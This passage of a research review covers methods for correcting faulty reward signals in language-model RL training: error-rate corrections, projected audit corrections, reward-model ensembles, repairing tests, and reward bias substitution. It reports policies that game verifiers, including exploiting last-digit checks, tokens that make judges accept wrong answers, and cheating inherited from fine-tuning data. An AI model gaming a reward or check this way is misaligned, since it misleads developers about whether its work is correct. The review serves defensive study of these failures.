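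In another test, the verifier's false-negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the format of the prompt and response. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score to 17.6%, while the two corrections brought it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The decline is surprising because J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the verifier's errors should only have slowed learning.

Both corrections fail when errors depend more strongly on content, because a single error rate can't describe such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on answer keys copied from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. J is negative for those questions, even if its average over the dataset is high. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

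### Using correct labels during training

Developers need information that the verifier doesn't provide to guard against exploitable errors. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses without also losing correct ones, because the record doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong. The result also applies to KL penalties, since they depend only on the policy.

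Their projected audit correction uses correct labels for a sample of the accepted responses. Let g be the direction of parameter change that most increases the acceptance rate, and h the direction that most increases the probability of the responses that auditors found to be wrong. Moving against h would make those responses rarer, but it could also suppress right answers that resemble them. The method therefore first removes the part of h that points along g:

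h′ = h − (h·g / |g|²) × g

update = g − μ × h′

where μ sets the strength of the correction. Because h′ is at right angles to g, the acceptance rate rises as fast as before. If the verifier accepts all right answers, every accepted response is either right or wrongly accepted, so any probability that the correction takes from the wrong ones goes to the right ones.

If updates are exact and very small, and audits cover every wrongly accepted response, a large enough μ makes wrong responses rarer and right ones more common. The share of wrong responses may not reach zero if the verifier's reward keeps favouring them, but the proof gives an upper limit that falls as μ increases.

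Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Under plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With projected audit correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors labelled every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them.

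This is a very favourable test, because the task has one obvious shortcut and the audits are always right. Labelling a quarter of the accepted answers would also be expensive at scale, and could require more than a million labels in a run with 5.3 million answers, like DeepSeek's. Neither this method nor alternating between the faulty verifier and a correct one removes a harmless-looking habit that accompanies correct answers, such as opening with "Certainly".

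### Several reward models at once

Developers can also score each response with several reward models and use the average or, to be cautious, the lowest score. If only one of five models adds 0.6 points for triple spaces, the average rises by 0.12 and the lowest score may not change. But if all five add 0.12 for length, both the average and the lowest score rise by 0.12.

An average of the five models in the earlier format tests would partly cancel their conflicting biases about emojis but keep their shared preference for bold text. Training several reward models on the same labels can reduce fitting errors, but they all learn the raters' biases.

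Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation, but the title of one study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Gupta and Joshi describe a method of combining judges' verdicts that allows for shared errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

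### Repairing the source

Fixing the labels or tests is often simpler than correcting for their errors. Gupta and Joshi note that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys. Errors can be concentrated enough that fixing them takes little work. In Zhang's study of Python problems, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. In the experiments where some models learned to cheat from a few examples in their fine-tuning data, selecting that data by true reward removed the inherited cheating.

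Closing a loophole does not prevent the policy from finding another. One group searched for tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before did so again. But a new search still found tokens that made the improved judges accept wrong answers 9–31% of the time.

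Removing a faulty reward stops it from reinforcing a habit further, but doesn't undo what the model has already learned. When OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, the next model's training was already under way. Removing a biased signal may also lose useful information, such as what users dislike.

### When removing one bias enlarges another

Even an exact correction can have side effects, because biases may have been offsetting each other. Suppose half of a reference policy's answers are long, and 80% of the long answers but only 20% of the short ones hedge. The reward model adds 0.12 for length and 0.12 for confidence, meaning the absence of hedging. At λ = 0.1, training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 63%. If developers remove the length bias exactly, training instead raises that share to 77%, because the reward no longer favors long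 answers, most of which hedge. The share of long answers falls to 34%, below the original 50%.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify corrections by how each one affects the true reward and the biases it did not target.

| True reward after the correction | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with a hidden side effect |
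| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to estimate the bias. A correction may succeed when the bias is estimated from human labels but fail when it is estimated from a judge's labels.

The paper's main example of harmful substitution is an experiment with a length penalty, in which answers became shorter, more confident and, on open questions, less accurate. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, which is large compared with the 2.5 points the reward model adds for invented details. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the model's stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Shorter answers may leave less room for reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy.

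Other biases could also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. But in the training experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly.

They also retested a published method for removing length bias. When they pooled answers to all prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the new bias affects them even though the pooled correlation does not reveal it.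 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* had already found that a length correction does not relieve overoptimisation and might worsen it.

In a survey of 30 published corrections, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For twelve others, the papers reported a higher true reward after optimisation but not the effect on other biases. The corrections may still have worked, but their side effects are unknown.

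### Which method suits which error

The kind of error largely determines which of these methods can help.

| Method | Random errors | Systematic biases | Exploitable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same source | Average out | Remain | Remain |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Can lower final accuracy | Limits the shift | Fails if some errors are extreme |
| Correction for known error rates | Restores the signal | Fails where J is negative | Untested |
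| Several reward models | Reduces independent errors | Removes only biases they don't share | Helps if few of them accept the trigger |
| Penalty for one behaviour | No benefit | Offsets that bias but may enlarge another | Policy may evade the detector |
| Repair of labels and tests | Seldom worth the cost | Works where reviewers look | Closes known loopholes |
| Audits during training | Seldom worth the cost | Catch biases that make answers wrong | Worked on one simple task |

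Developers can combine these methods, but Gupta and Joshi found none shown to work against all three kinds of error. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Methods that remove a systematic bias shared by all reward models, such as a slight preference for length, require someone to identify the bias first or supply labels that don't contain it.
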